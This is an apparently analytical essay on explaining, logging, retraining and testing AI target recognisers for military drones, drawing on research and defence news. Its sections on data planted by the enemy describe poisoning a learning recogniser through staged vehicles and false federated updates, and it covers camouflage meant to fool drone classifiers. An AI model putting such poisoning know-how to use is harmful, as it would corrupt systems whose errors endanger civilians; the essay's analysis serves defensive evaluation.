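Even an accurate explanation is useful during a mission only if it improves somebody's decision. There is little evidence on this from soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares respondents from the United States Military Academy with the general public on a task close to air defence. They identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they give an answer, then confirm or revise it after seeing an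 AI suggestion, which can be right or wrong and have high or low confidence. A control group receives no suggestion. This design tests whether people defer to the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Also giving half of them a heatmap would test whether an explanation improves their decisions.

Hill and Blair cite a simulation of a Taiwan crisis, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, in which leaders slowed down to question the logic of AI recommendations. Whether slowing down helped or hurt depends on how good the recommendations were.

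Civilian experiments give more direct, though mixed, evidence. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gave participants AI advice with explanations, either from LIME or from a generative model, and put some of them under time pressure. The researchers measured how often people switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Time pressure reduced both, significantly so with the generated explanations. It also slightly lowered overall accuracy (a coefficient of −0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to −0.01). Participants under pressure relied more on the AI, including when it was wrong.

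Many people barely read an AI's explanations even when they can take their time. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), 300 online participants made decisions about student support with help from an AI. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on its explanation. The median time for a final decision was 5.9 seconds, although some people took several minutes. Soldiers might read more carefully because lives are at stake, but they would also have more distractions.

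The best evidence for explanations comes from factory inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people looked for defects in 200 product images. Those who received explanations did better than those who received only the AI's verdict, and were no slower, averaging 4.50 seconds an image against 4.61. Explanations can therefore help people who decide in under five seconds. However, an inspector knows what a sound product looks like and can see at once whether there is a scratch where the explanation points. A drone operator with a clear picture of the tractor can check an explanation in much the same way, but an officer reading a name on a list has nothing on the screen that could confirm or refute the reason given.

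### Who are explanations for?

Wood argues that explanations have little to offer the people who use AI weapons in combat. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. If nobody supervises a weapon while it operates, nobody can read its explanations then. A list drawn up beforehand of everything that might influence its decisions would be either too long to use or incomplete.
2. If somebody does supervise it, combat limits how much that person can read.
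3. An explanation short enough to read in that time will probably omit subtle factors behind the decision, including those that the system tends to get wrong.
4. An explanation that includes them will be long and technical, and soldiers would need training as computer scientists to use it.
5. Explanations therefore mainly help designers and troubleshooters, before and after deployment.

The first step is hard to dispute for a drone with no radio link. The third is weaker, because an incomplete explanation can still be enough to stop an attack. If a heat map highlights a hedge beside the supposed tank, the operator has a reason to hold fire without knowing anything else about the model, but a map that highlights the tank would not be a sufficient reason to fire. Short explanations may therefore be more useful for rejecting targets than for approving them, provided that users don't treat the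 absence of an obvious fault as approval.

The conclusion also allows for work in the field, because the argument is about engagements. "After deployment" can mean the evening after a patrol, and a troubleshooter can work in a barn a few kilometres from the front. A crew can still complete the tractor test between missions.

Wood would put more effort into making users familiar with a system. He compares an opaque system to a combat dog, whose handler can predict its behaviour without knowing what it is thinking, and would do so better than an animal psychologist who had never met it. He worries that explanations could make armed forces think that anyone can operate any system, or become a formality before deployment. The dog comparison is persuasive for a system that stays the same, but an operator who has spent months learning how a recogniser behaves may have to start again when engineers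 replace its weights.

As an alternative to explanation, Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AIs analyse the same problem, with a person stepping in when they disagree, much as artillery crews compare separately calculated firing data. Their proposal is for strategic advice, but it would work for recognisers too. If two recognisers each mislabel 9% of tractors and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same tractor only 0.8% of the time. If both learned from the same muddy pictures of tanks, the figure could be close to 9%, and their agreement would add almost no evidence that the label is right.

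### The case for weapons that nobody can explain

Some scholars go further than Wood and argue that armed forces should be free to use models that nobody can explain, as long as they validate them thoroughly. They consider explainability desirable but not necessary. Their main argument is that if an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than an explainable one, choosing the explainable one leads to more deaths, and mostly helps people understand errors after they have happened.

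Rudin rejects the underlying assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her clearest example is a model of three short rules, based on age and criminal record, that predicts rearrest about as well as a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs. She had not met a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model, but she had worked in justice, medicine, energy and finance, where the data are often tables of meaningful facts. She concedes that images are harder, but thinks designers can make image models somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy.

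Her experience of predicting failures in New York's electrical grid may be more relevant to weapons. The choice of algorithm changed performance there by at most 1%, while interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and led to significant improvements. A team that finds its recogniser relies on mud can collect better pictures and train a more accurate model. The accuracy argument also applies only to replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one. Drawing a heatmap doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

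Defenders of opaque models also argue that it may be safer never to produce explanations, because an enemy who obtained them could learn what a model responds to and design better camouflage. Rudin replies to the civilian version of this argument that people can usually game a system only if it is badly designed. If a credit score measures the right things, people raise it by becoming more creditworthy. This reply doesn't apply to war, because even with a well-designed model, an enemy who knew what it measured could get better at hiding tanks. A stronger reply is that the enemy may be able to get the same information from a captured weapon. Ukrainian investigators could read the unencrypted computers in Russian drones, and an enemy who recovers a model's weights can produce heatmaps of what it responds to. Encrypting the weapon would therefore protect this information better than withholding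 explanations from its users.

Trusting a system because it keeps being right is reasonable only if users find out when it was wrong, and after many strikes they do not. This weakens the remaining argument, which is that people come to trust such a system whether or not they can explain it, and that their trust is reasonable if false alarms are rare and the circumstances support the system's assessment. A record built up in winter may also be a poor guide to how the system will perform in spring. Patriot crews trusted their software in 2003, but its record against missiles gave them little warning of how it would treat friendly aircraft.

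### Does the law require an explanation?

The legal scholars Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that fully opaque AI could put a state in breach of the law of armed conflict. No rule bans opacity itself, but before an attack commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm against the anticipated military advantage and take feasible precautions. They cannot do this for a weapon whose behaviour they cannot foresee. After an attack, states must act to stop violations from recurring and prosecute the gravest ones. If nobody can tell why the weapon hit a civilian, it is hard to prevent a repetition or to convict a user who could not have foreseen the result, so opacity may shield the people responsible.

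A commander can foresee what a weapon will do without being able to explain why. Suppose tests show that the recogniser finds 90% of armoured vehicles and mislabels 9% of tractors as armoured vehicles, and the commander expects 5 armoured vehicles and 40 tractors in the area. The drone will then flag about 4.5 armoured vehicles and 3.6 tractors, so about 44% of its alarms will be false. That is enough to make an unsupervised attack look very hard to justify, even without an explanation of any label. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the test pictures match these particular fields, and an explanation can help to show where they differ. For example, if it shows that mud is causing the tractors to be mislabelled, the commander should expect more errors after rain.

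Kwik and Van Engers are closer to Wood on timing than their conclusion suggests. They do not expect a commander who lacks technical knowledge or an expert's help to trace an algorithm on the spot, and they doubt it would be reasonable to demand this when lives are at stake. They want algorithms to be interpretable during development, followed by plain instructions about when not to use the weapon. How far commanders may rely on that earlier work is a separate legal question. There is still a duty to investigate afterwards, but the investigation depends on evidence that may be destroyed with the weapon.

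### What a system should record

A useful log lets someone who was not there repeat the decision and check what happened before and after it. The drone's log would need at least the following.

| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| The frame exactly as the model received it, after any resizing | Whether the fault lay in the camera, the resizing or the model |
| An identifier for the exact weights and software | Which model to run again |
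| The threshold, permitted area and list of target types | Whether a setting let the label through |
| Scores for every class and box, including those below the threshold | How close the decision was, and what the model nearly flagged |
| Time, position, height, and camera zoom and exposure | Whether light, distance or angle played a part |
| What appeared on each screen, and when each person acted | Whether anybody had a chance to see a tractor |
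| Commands to the autopilot or weapon, and what followed | Whether the model or something else caused the harm |

Most of this data takes up little space. If the text takes a kilobyte per frame, an hour at ten frames a second comes to 36 megabytes. But each uncompressed image takes about 1.2 megabytes, so an hour of them fills 44 gigabytes. A drone that returns can store that much, or keep only the frames around each detection.

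A drone that explodes on its target has to transmit its evidence before impact. Over a weak link carrying 100 kilobits a second, the text for one frame would take less than a tenth of a second to send, and the full picture about 98 seconds. A crop of 100 by 100 pixels around the target would take 2.4 seconds, which may be feasible during the final approach. But the crop would leave out most of the mud, and investigators would need to see both the mud and the loader to tell the two explanations apart. Compressing the whole frame may be a better compromise, though the model might score the compressed copy slightly differently. If jamming cuts the link, any evidence the drone hasn't already sent is lost.

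A system that learns during use must also save the weights it used for each decision, because a later version may give a different answer. A decision-support system that uses a language model should keep the full prompt, the documents it drew on, the model version and the settings that control randomness in its output. If the model gave reasons, the log should record them as output, not as an established explanation of the recommendation. When several models contribute to one recommendation, the log should record each model's output separately. Kwik and Van Engers note that a system can remain opaque as a whole even when people can interpret every model in it.

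An enemy who captures a readable log learns what the drone was looking for and where it had been. Encryption reduces that risk, provided the drone does not carry the key. A more common problem may be that the system saves only its alarms. That would be enough to investigate the tractor, but not an armoured vehicle that the recogniser missed, so the system should also keep a random sample of the frames in which it found nothing.

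## Can a deployed model be changed at the point of use?

Suppose the photographs of the borrowed tractor suggest that its raised loader caused the misidentification. The crew want the drone to stop mistaking tractors for armoured vehicles, preferably before its next flight. They could change a setting, load another stored model, or have somebody retrain the current one. A drone could also keep learning by itself in the air, which is the hardest option to do safely.

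### Changing a setting

In an invented test, the drone photographs 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military and 980 are civilian. With the threshold at 0.75, the system finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags about 20 civilian objects. At 0.85 it finds 14 and wrongly flags about 5. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of military objects that the system finds. Engineers often combine the two in a score called F1:

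$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{found}}{2 \times \text{found} + \text{wrongly flagged} + \text{missed}}$$

| Threshold | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 47% | 90% | 0.62 |
| 0.85 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 74% | 70% | 0.72 |

The stricter threshold has the better F1 score, but F1 weights a missed tank and a flagged tractor equally, which few commanders would do. The better choice depends on whether a person reviews the flags. If so, that person can check 38 pictures in a few minutes, and the lower threshold misses fewer tanks. If flags go straight to the autopilot, about one attack in four targets a civilian object even at the stricter threshold.

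The crew can make the change in seconds and undo it just as fast. They see the number of flags fall from 38 to 19, which looks like success, but they don't see that the drone now misses four more armoured vehicles. The figures also depend on the mix of objects. In an area where only 2 in 1,000 objects are military, the stricter threshold would find one or two of them and still flag about 5 civilian objects, so nearly four in five flags would be wrong.

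Changing the threshold does not make the model better at telling tractors from tanks, so some tractors will score above even the stricter threshold. Excluding the farms from the permitted area would more reliably protect tractors parked there, but tractors also drive on roads, and an enemy who noticed the exclusion could park tanks in the farmyards.

### Loading a stored model

A unit that has kept other versions of the recogniser can load one in minutes, which helps if the current version is wrong for the place or season. In TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*, Andreas Hellander, head of the Swedish company Scaleout, gives the example of a model trained in a desert that works badly in a town. If mud were causing the tractor errors, a version trained on pictures of ploughed fields might avoid them. But if the tractor's raised loader is the cause, and no version was trained on pictures of raised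 loaders, swapping versions will probably not help.

The crew can make a first comparison themselves by running both versions over the day's saved frames. A laptop processing 30 frames a second would get through 10,000 in under six minutes. The crew would then look only at the frames where the versions disagree, so they would not find tanks that both versions miss.

### Retraining, step by step

Retraining can enable the recogniser to identify a tractor with a raised loader as a tractor. The times in the table are rough guesses for a case with 400 new pictures and 50 drones.

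| Step | Where it can happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Collect pictures | Over the fields, or behind the lines with a borrowed tractor | An afternoon to several days |
| Label them | On any laptop | 3 hours 20 minutes, at 30 seconds each |
| Train | On a strong computer in a vehicle or building, or far to the rear | 3 hours |
| Test on stored pictures | On the same computer, if it holds labelled pictures of every class | 1 hour |
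| Compress for the drone's chip, and test again | On the same computer | 1 hour |
| Sign | Wherever the holder of the key is | Seconds, plus the wait for approval |
| Send | By radio, cable or courier | 4 minutes by weak radio link |
| Install | At each drone, on the ground | 4 hours 10 minutes, at 5 minutes each |

Once the images have been collected, changing the model takes about 13 hours, provided that the person who holds the key is available and approves the change. Flight trials could add days. These estimates don't establish how much testing is enough.

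Software can shorten the search for useful pictures. In TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*, Hellander describes programs that pick out uncertain detections, unfamiliar objects and changed conditions. A person still has to label the selected pictures. A new enemy vehicle is harder to label than a tractor, which is common on farms and easy for anyone to recognise. The only pictures of the vehicle may be a few distant, blurred frames, and labellers may disagree about what they show.

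Training a model in the field may be practical. *Pagoda* (2025) says Nvidia's AGX Orin, a computer small enough to hold in one hand, can train and fine-tune a variety of models. It has 64 gigabytes of memory and draws 72 watts, which a vehicle can easily supply. *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* (2025) measured training on three older computers from the same family and used the results to predict how much time and energy each pass through the training images would take. A crew could use such a prediction to judge whether training would finish before the next launch. However, the same paper calls training on these devices "poorly explored".

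Compression, or quantisation, rounds the model's numbers so that they take up less memory and the chip can multiply them faster. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, and a 3-bit number only eight. Engineers choose the range those values cover by running the model on sample pictures. If fog or snow later shifts the numbers inside the model, the fixed range no longer fits them well. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026) reports tests of an image classifier on photographs degraded by effects such as noise, blur and weather. The classifier labelled 55.6% correctly at full precision, 47.7% at six bits and 28.4% at three. The model also has to pass its test after compression, on the kind of pictures the drone will take.

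A signature is a number calculated from the model file with a secret key. The drone checks the signature and refuses any file that has been altered or comes from an unauthorised source. The supplier may hold the key, in which case a unit that can do all the other steps still can't install its own model.

The pictures take longer to send by radio than the finished model. Three million weights at one byte each make a 3-megabyte file, which takes four minutes to send over the 100-kilobit link in the earlier logging example. The 400 pictures, compressed to 200 kilobytes each, would take nearly two hours in the other direction. When jamming cuts the link, a courier can carry either on a memory card. Hellander also mentions that a mixed fleet is difficult to update safely. Drones with different chips may each need their own compressed file and test.

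### How long it has taken in exercises

The few published times are longer than 13 hours. In November 2025 the commander of the US Army's 4th Infantry Division said his soldiers had spent a week training models to recognise old vehicles used as targets on a firing range. Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) reports that staff from AI companies helped on the ground, and that the system was so far good at identifying one type of target. Old vehicles on a known range are also easier to recognise than vehicles moving among farm traffic.

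The US Navy cut the time to update target-recognition models for underwater drones from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. The Navy used the new process in an exercise in autumn 2023. Verdict attributes the figure to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran the project with the Navy, so the claim of success comes from one of the project's sponsors. A few days is fast enough to update a model during a campaign, but not during a mission.

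The US Army wants soldiers and developers to be able to fine-tune models closer to the front, or "at the edge", according to the official in charge of command-and-control programmes, quoted in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025). A colonel in the same article says that storage and computing are almost unconstrained at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". In October 2026, ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reported that an Army research centre had adapted its recognition software using feedback from an operational unit, but that a live flight test was still to come.

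Meanwhile, the enemy can repaint its vehicles. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes Russian military trucks that appeared in 2026 with vivid stripes, apparently to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, and that the paint could then change again. A truck with a swirling pattern has already appeared. Labelling 3,000 pictures at 30 seconds each would take one person 25 hours, which is probably longer than it takes to paint a truck.

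Nobody has published measurements of how well the paint works. Humphreys says a human can easily see through it, so sending images of doubtful vehicles to a person may be faster than retraining, as long as there is a communications link. A hasty repair could also endanger civilians. The Belgian robotics specialist Geert De Cubber warns in the same article against a model that learns from military buses and generalises to school buses. A model trained to treat bold stripes as military might similarly mistake a brightly painted delivery van for a military vehicle.

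### What a local repair can break

The model uses the same weights to recognize tractors and tanks, and training reduces its errors only on the pictures in the training set. If all 400 pictures show tractors, the model can easily get them right by answering "tractor" for almost anything standing in a field, including tanks it used to recognize. Engineers call this sudden loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

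*Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) measured how much a detector that finds drones in thermal video forgets when it is trained on new data. The detector was trained on three collections of video in turn and tested on the first collection after each stage. It was scored by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The score on the first collection was 0.673 after the first stage and 0.640 after the second. It fell to 0.068, a loss of 90%, after training on the third collection, which consisted almost entirely of tiny, distant drones. The detector could no longer find large drones at all, and it scored only 0.083 on the third collection.

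The size of the change to the weights was a poor indicator of harm. On a similarity measure where 1 means the weights still point in the same direction, the weights before and after the harmful third round of training scored 0.987. The second round changed them more, with a score of 0.935, but did little harm. A unit therefore cannot assume that a small change to the weights is safe.

Mixing 300 pictures from the first collection into the new training, with equal numbers of tiny, small, normal and large drones, cut the loss from 0.605 to 0.311. Choosing the pictures at random within each size group cut it to 0.221. Each result comes from a single run, and even the smaller loss is a third of the original score. For the tractor repair, a unit should therefore also have labelled pictures of tanks and trucks. A few hundred fit on any memory card, but an enemy who captured the card would learn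 what the model had trained on.

Adding 400 tractors is a smaller change than switching to tiny drones, so it might damage the model much less. The second round of training in the same experiment lowered the score by only 5%. In that round, the researchers used distillation, which penalises the new model for departing from the old one's outputs. They did not run the round without the penalty, so distillation may not be the only reason the loss was small. *STAR-IOD* (2026), which adds classes to a detector for overhead images, also kept much of the earlier skill, with scores above 80% on planes and ships, though most of the old classes lost some accuracy. Results vary widely with the method. In *CL-CLIP* (2026), several detectors did well on new classes after step-by-step training but lost almost all their ability to detect the old ones.

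Testing a modified detector only on the objects it was modified to recognize can miss damage to how it handles others. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, fine-tuned general-purpose detectors for narrow jobs and tested them on objects outside those jobs. The detectors became more accurate on the job but worse at detecting other objects. One still drew a box around about three quarters of the other objects, but its average precision on them, which also depends on naming them correctly, fell from 55.64 to 7.17 out of 100. In a weapon, mislabeling an object could be worse than missing it. A unit that tested its tractor repair only on tractors and tanks would learn nothing about how the model now treats ambulances.

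Bui and colleagues also found a partial remedy that needs no further training. They mixed a quarter of the old model back into the new one:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = 0.25\,\theta_{\text{old}} + 0.75\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, plus the averages that some layers store. If a weight was 0.40 before retraining and 0.80 after it, the mixed model uses 0.70. Mixing recovered some of the lost coverage in every combination tried, and lowered accuracy on the job itself by at most 2.47 points. A laptop with both versions in uncompressed form could do the calculation in seconds. But the mixed model is a third model that nobody has tested, and it may bring back some of the tractor errors.

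A repair can also fit one location too closely. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that repeatedly tuning a military model for one setting can make it worse in others that it once learned but that nobody has tested in the field. They give no measurements, but the experiments on forgetting make the warning credible. If the drone unit then moves to a different region, the repaired model may perform worse there than the original.

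### Teaching a new class from five pictures

A crew that wants a quick repair may have far fewer than 400 images. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (Islam, 2026) tested how well a detector could learn new classes, such as ten similar car models or ten kinds of gull and tern, from five labelled images of each. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the detector's score on its 80 original classes by 47 to 51 points out of 100.

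Islam then had an AI coding agent write a program that set only the weights for the new classes and for "no object". The original classes lost 1.0 point on average and 5.5 in the worst run, but the class closest to the new ones lost up to 33.3 points. For instance, the detector could get much worse at "bird" when it learned gulls and terns. Some of that loss may be harmless, since a gull that the detector now calls a gull no longer counts as a bird. In the tractor example, a new class for tractors with raised loaders would probably interfere most with the existing tractor class, but detection of armoured vehicles might also get worse, because the model already confuses tractors with them.

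The method that did best left the detector's weights unchanged. A small separate classifier sorted the detector's boxes into the new classes, using measurements the detector had already calculated.

| Method, with five pictures per class | F1 on new classes, out of 100 | Points lost on the original classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 35.2 | 49.1 |
| Weights set by the AI agent's program | 41.6 | 1.0 |
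| Separate classifier | 71.2 | 0.0 |

For the drone, this would mean leaving the recogniser unchanged and adding a second check to each box it labels "armoured vehicle". The check could reject tractors, but it could also reject real tanks, so it would need its own test. It could not recover tanks that the recogniser never boxed. The separate classifier scored 95.3 on car models but only 30.4 on ships seen from a satellite. The ship result is a reason to doubt that five pictures would be enough for a drone looking down from a height.

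### New errors and old habits

A new version can be better overall and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old recogniser labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and the new one 930. The new one may have corrected 50 errors and introduced 20. Researchers call the 20 negative flips, and their rate is the share of previously correct answers that are now wrong:

$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{20}{900} \approx 2.2\%$$

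According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips, where an updated classifier gets wrong what the old one got right, are most likely when engineers add classes. The model has to fit more classes into the same space, so the margins between them shrink. Even answers that the old model gave with high confidence can flip, so rechecking only the doubtful cases would not protect the crew.

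Decision-support systems that use language models have the same problem, because an update can raise their average score while making some previously correct answers wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no universal warning sign identifies these answers in advance. Staff who want to know which recommendations an update has changed would have to run old cases through both versions.

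Users also have to relearn where the system is weak. In the earlier invented test, the recogniser mislabelled 18 of 200 tractors. Suppose the crew know that raised loaders cause these errors and catch 15 of them, leaving 3. A retrained version makes only 8 errors, but they involve hay balers, which the crew have no reason to suspect. If the crew catch 3 of those, 5 remain. The combined performance of crew and model is then worse even though the model has improved, at least until the crew learn to spot the new errors. A short note with each version, showing examples of what it now gets wrong, might prevent this if testers found those errors.

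### Learning in flight

A drone that learned during use would not have to wait for a new version of its model, but it would have to train on its own computer, which has less memory than training normally needs. A computer running a model can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. Training requires it to keep many of those results, work backwards through the layers and store a correction for each weight it adjusts. The drone's software may also lack the code for this backward pass, which gradient heatmaps need too.

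Cha and colleagues tested onboard learning on an 8-gigabyte Jetson Orin Nano. *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a Swedish demonstration weapon carried the same type of computer in early 2026. None of the four methods that adjust weights by backpropagation fit in memory when the computer processed 64 images at once. With 16 images, three of them fit but took 1.9 to 3.8 times as long as running the model alone. Onboard learning is therefore possible but slow and limited by memory, at least for a model of that size.

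The researchers' own method leaves the weights alone. It tracks the average and spread of the numbers passing through parts of the model and shifts them back towards the values that they had when engineers compressed it:

$$\hat{x} = \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x - \mu_{\text{now}})\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{then}}}{\sigma_{\text{now}}} + \mu_{\text{then}}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the spread. Suppose one of these numbers used to average 10 with a spread of 2, and in fog averages 7 with a spread of 1. Full correction would change a value of 8 to 12, while the half-strength formula changes it to 10. At six bits, this correction raised accuracy on the degraded photographs from 47.7% to 54.4%. It took about 7 or 8% more time on the Orin Nano and used almost no extra memory.

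That may help a drone in fog, but it will not correct the misidentified tractor, because the method has no labels identifying the object as a farm machine. Some methods that do change weights could even make the error worse. One of them, TENT, adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident, so a tractor's score for "armoured vehicle" could rise from 0.80 towards 0.90.

An operator who rejects a label supplies the missing information, but one correction is very little to learn from, and the operator may be wrong. Hellander says onboard learning exists in research, but that "uncontrolled mid-mission retraining creates serious assurance problems". In Scaleout's approach, small drones typically only run the model, while a ground computer retrains it and a person approves the result. Power is another reason to keep training on the ground. The larger AGX Orin draws 72 watts, which a truck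 can easily supply, but on a small drone that power would come from the battery that also drives the propellers.

### Sharing what units learn

One unit may see too few tractors to retrain a model well, and may not want to send its footage anywhere. Federated learning lets several units train together without pooling their pictures. Each trains a copy of the model on its own pictures and sends only the new weights to a central computer. That computer averages them, giving more influence to units with more pictures, and sends the result back for another round:

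$$\theta = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,\theta_k$$

$N_k$ is the number of pictures unit $k$ has, and $N$ is the total. If three units have 100, 300 and 600 pictures and arrive at values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one weight, the shared value is 0.44.

*Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), by the software company Sherpa.ai, tested federated training on drone pictures of tanks, artillery, soldiers and other military subjects, divided unevenly among four simulated drones. A model trained on one drone's pictures alone scored an average precision of 0.47. Federated training raised this to 0.71, close to the 0.73 of a model trained on all the pictures in one place. This is strong evidence that averaging weights can replace pooling pictures, although the company was testing its own product. The test doesn't show that drones can do the training, because the simulated drones were rented cloud computers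 with graphics processors. The pictures were also correctly labelled from the start, and units in combat would first have to label their own.

Federated learning does not always save radio time either. The company used ten training rounds. With three million weights at four bytes each, every unit would send and receive a total of 24 megabytes per round. Ten rounds would come to 240 megabytes and take over five hours on the 100-kilobit link, while sending 1,000 compressed pictures once would take about four and a half hours. The method is more attractive when units hold many thousands of pictures, or when sending the pictures would reveal too much.

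Scaleout is adapting the idea for armies. According to TecnoAndroid, drones, pilots' tablets and command posts would occasionally send selected updates to computers at platoon or company level. Those computers would retrain the model and send back new versions when a connection was available. Hellander aims to release several versions within a single day or operation, but this has not yet been done in combat.

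Jamming slows this process without necessarily stopping it. Tom's Hardware, drawing on Scaleout's account, describes a Swedish Air Force demonstration in which the company cut the link to one of two ground computers. The disconnected computer kept detecting and logging objects. When the link returned, it sent its backlog in order of priority, with critical alerts ahead of model updates. Hellander adds that training can continue with whichever units are still reachable. However, the most heavily jammed units are often nearest the enemy and probably the first to meet new camouflage. A shared model that learns mainly from well-connected units may therefore be slowest to learn what front-line units most need.

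### Data planted by the enemy

An enemy who knows that a system learns during combat can try to manipulate what it learns. Suppose a recogniser flags tractors with raised loaders as targets, crews reject them, and the recogniser learns from those rejections. The enemy could weld farm loaders onto a few tanks and drive them where drones will see them from a distance. If crews reject those too, the next version learns to ignore tanks with loaders, and every tank that carries one becomes safer. A model with fixed weights might also miss such a tank, but the crews' rejections would not make it worse at spotting others.

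Federated learning also lets an enemy who captures a unit's computer send false weights to the central one. In the example with three units, a fourth that claimed to have 9,000 pictures and sent a value of −1.0 would lower the shared weight from 0.44 to −0.86. The central computer can limit any one unit's share of the average and test each update before adding it. Hellander says that updates need to be "secured, validated and audited". An update that spoils the model only for tanks with loaders would be hard to catch, because it could pass every test that lacks such a tank. Someone who had the pictures might notice the loaders, but in federated learning the pictures stay with the units that took them.

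## How could anyone know that a changed system is fit to use?

The retrained recogniser has no test results of its own. It labelled 18 of 200 tractors as armoured vehicles when it was tested with its old weights, and the experiments on forgetting show that a small change to the weights can do a lot of damage. Engineers also cannot calculate the new error rate from the old one. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that testers of a complex system normally sample some conditions and interpolate between them. Machine learning lacks a theory that would predict what happens between the samples.

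Some changes need less new evidence than others. If testers saved the scores for every test picture, they can recount the errors at a new threshold in seconds without running the model again. A stored model already has its own test record. After retraining, testers can reuse the old test pictures, but they have to run the new weights on them because the old results no longer apply.

### How many trials are enough?

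Suppose the crew want to show that the repaired recogniser mislabels fewer than 1% of tractors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of labelling one tractor correctly is $1-p$, and the chance of labelling $n$ in a row correctly is $(1-p)^n$. This chance shrinks as the run gets longer, so a long run without errors makes a high error rate hard to believe. By convention, testers ask for a run so long that a model with error rate $p$ would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

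$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For an error rate of 1%, this gives −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the crew need 299 pictures. For 0.1%, they need 2,995. Testers call this 95% confidence, meaning a recogniser with an error rate of 1% or more would pass the 299-picture test at most one time in twenty.

A single error makes the test longer. The crew then have to count the chance of no errors plus the chance of exactly one:

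$$(1-p)^n + n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

At 1%, the smallest $n$ that satisfies this is 473. Strictly, the crew should choose the longer test before they start, because extending a failed test gives a bad model a second chance to pass.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no error | Trials with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how often the system is used. If 50 drones each see 40 tractors a day, a 1% rate means 20 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means two.

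The crew also need to know whether the new version still finds armoured vehicles. The old version missed one in ten, so they can't expect the new one to get through a test without misses. If it missed 16 of 160, the crew could say with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below 15%, so it could still be worse than the old version.

### Why combat breaks the arithmetic

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will be used. A drone that films one tractor for ten seconds at 30 frames a second collects 300 pictures, but these are closer to one trial than to 300, because if the recogniser gets the first one right it will probably get the rest right too.

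Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If each tractor appears in $m$ pictures and the results for the same tractor have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ pictures are worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 30 tractors, ten pictures of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 pictures count as about 55 independent ones. A perfect score then shows an error rate below about 5%, rather than 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats as an open question whether assuming independence always makes claims about software too optimistic. The assumption clearly does so for near-identical pictures, because a bad model is more likely to score perfectly when it is tested on only a few distinct tractors.

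Matching the test to the conditions of use is harder. The Department of Defense warns that testers learn little about unfamiliar conditions from test data too similar to the training data, while very different data can make a model fail without teaching them much. It adds that measures of how well data match the expected operating environment are generally lacking, so experts have to judge the match. If the crew test the repair on more pictures of the tractor they borrowed for training, the recogniser may score perfectly and still fail on a different make of tractor.

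The enemy partly determines what the drone will see in combat. Suppose one vehicle in ten is a type that was not in the test, and the recogniser gets half of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then at least 5%, even if it made no errors in 2,995 test trials. Testing it on more pictures of the same types of vehicle would not reveal this.

### What could a unit test overnight?

A laptop processing 30 pictures a second would get through 299 pictures of each of ten civilian vehicle types in under two minutes. But labelling them would again take one person about 25 hours, so a unit can finish this test overnight only if somebody has already labelled most of them.

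| What the unit wants to know | Where it could find out |
|---|---|
| Does the new version recognise tractors with raised loaders? | On a laptop, with pictures of tractors that were not in the training set |
| Does it still find tanks, and does it leave ambulances and buses alone? | On a laptop, if the unit holds labelled pictures of them |
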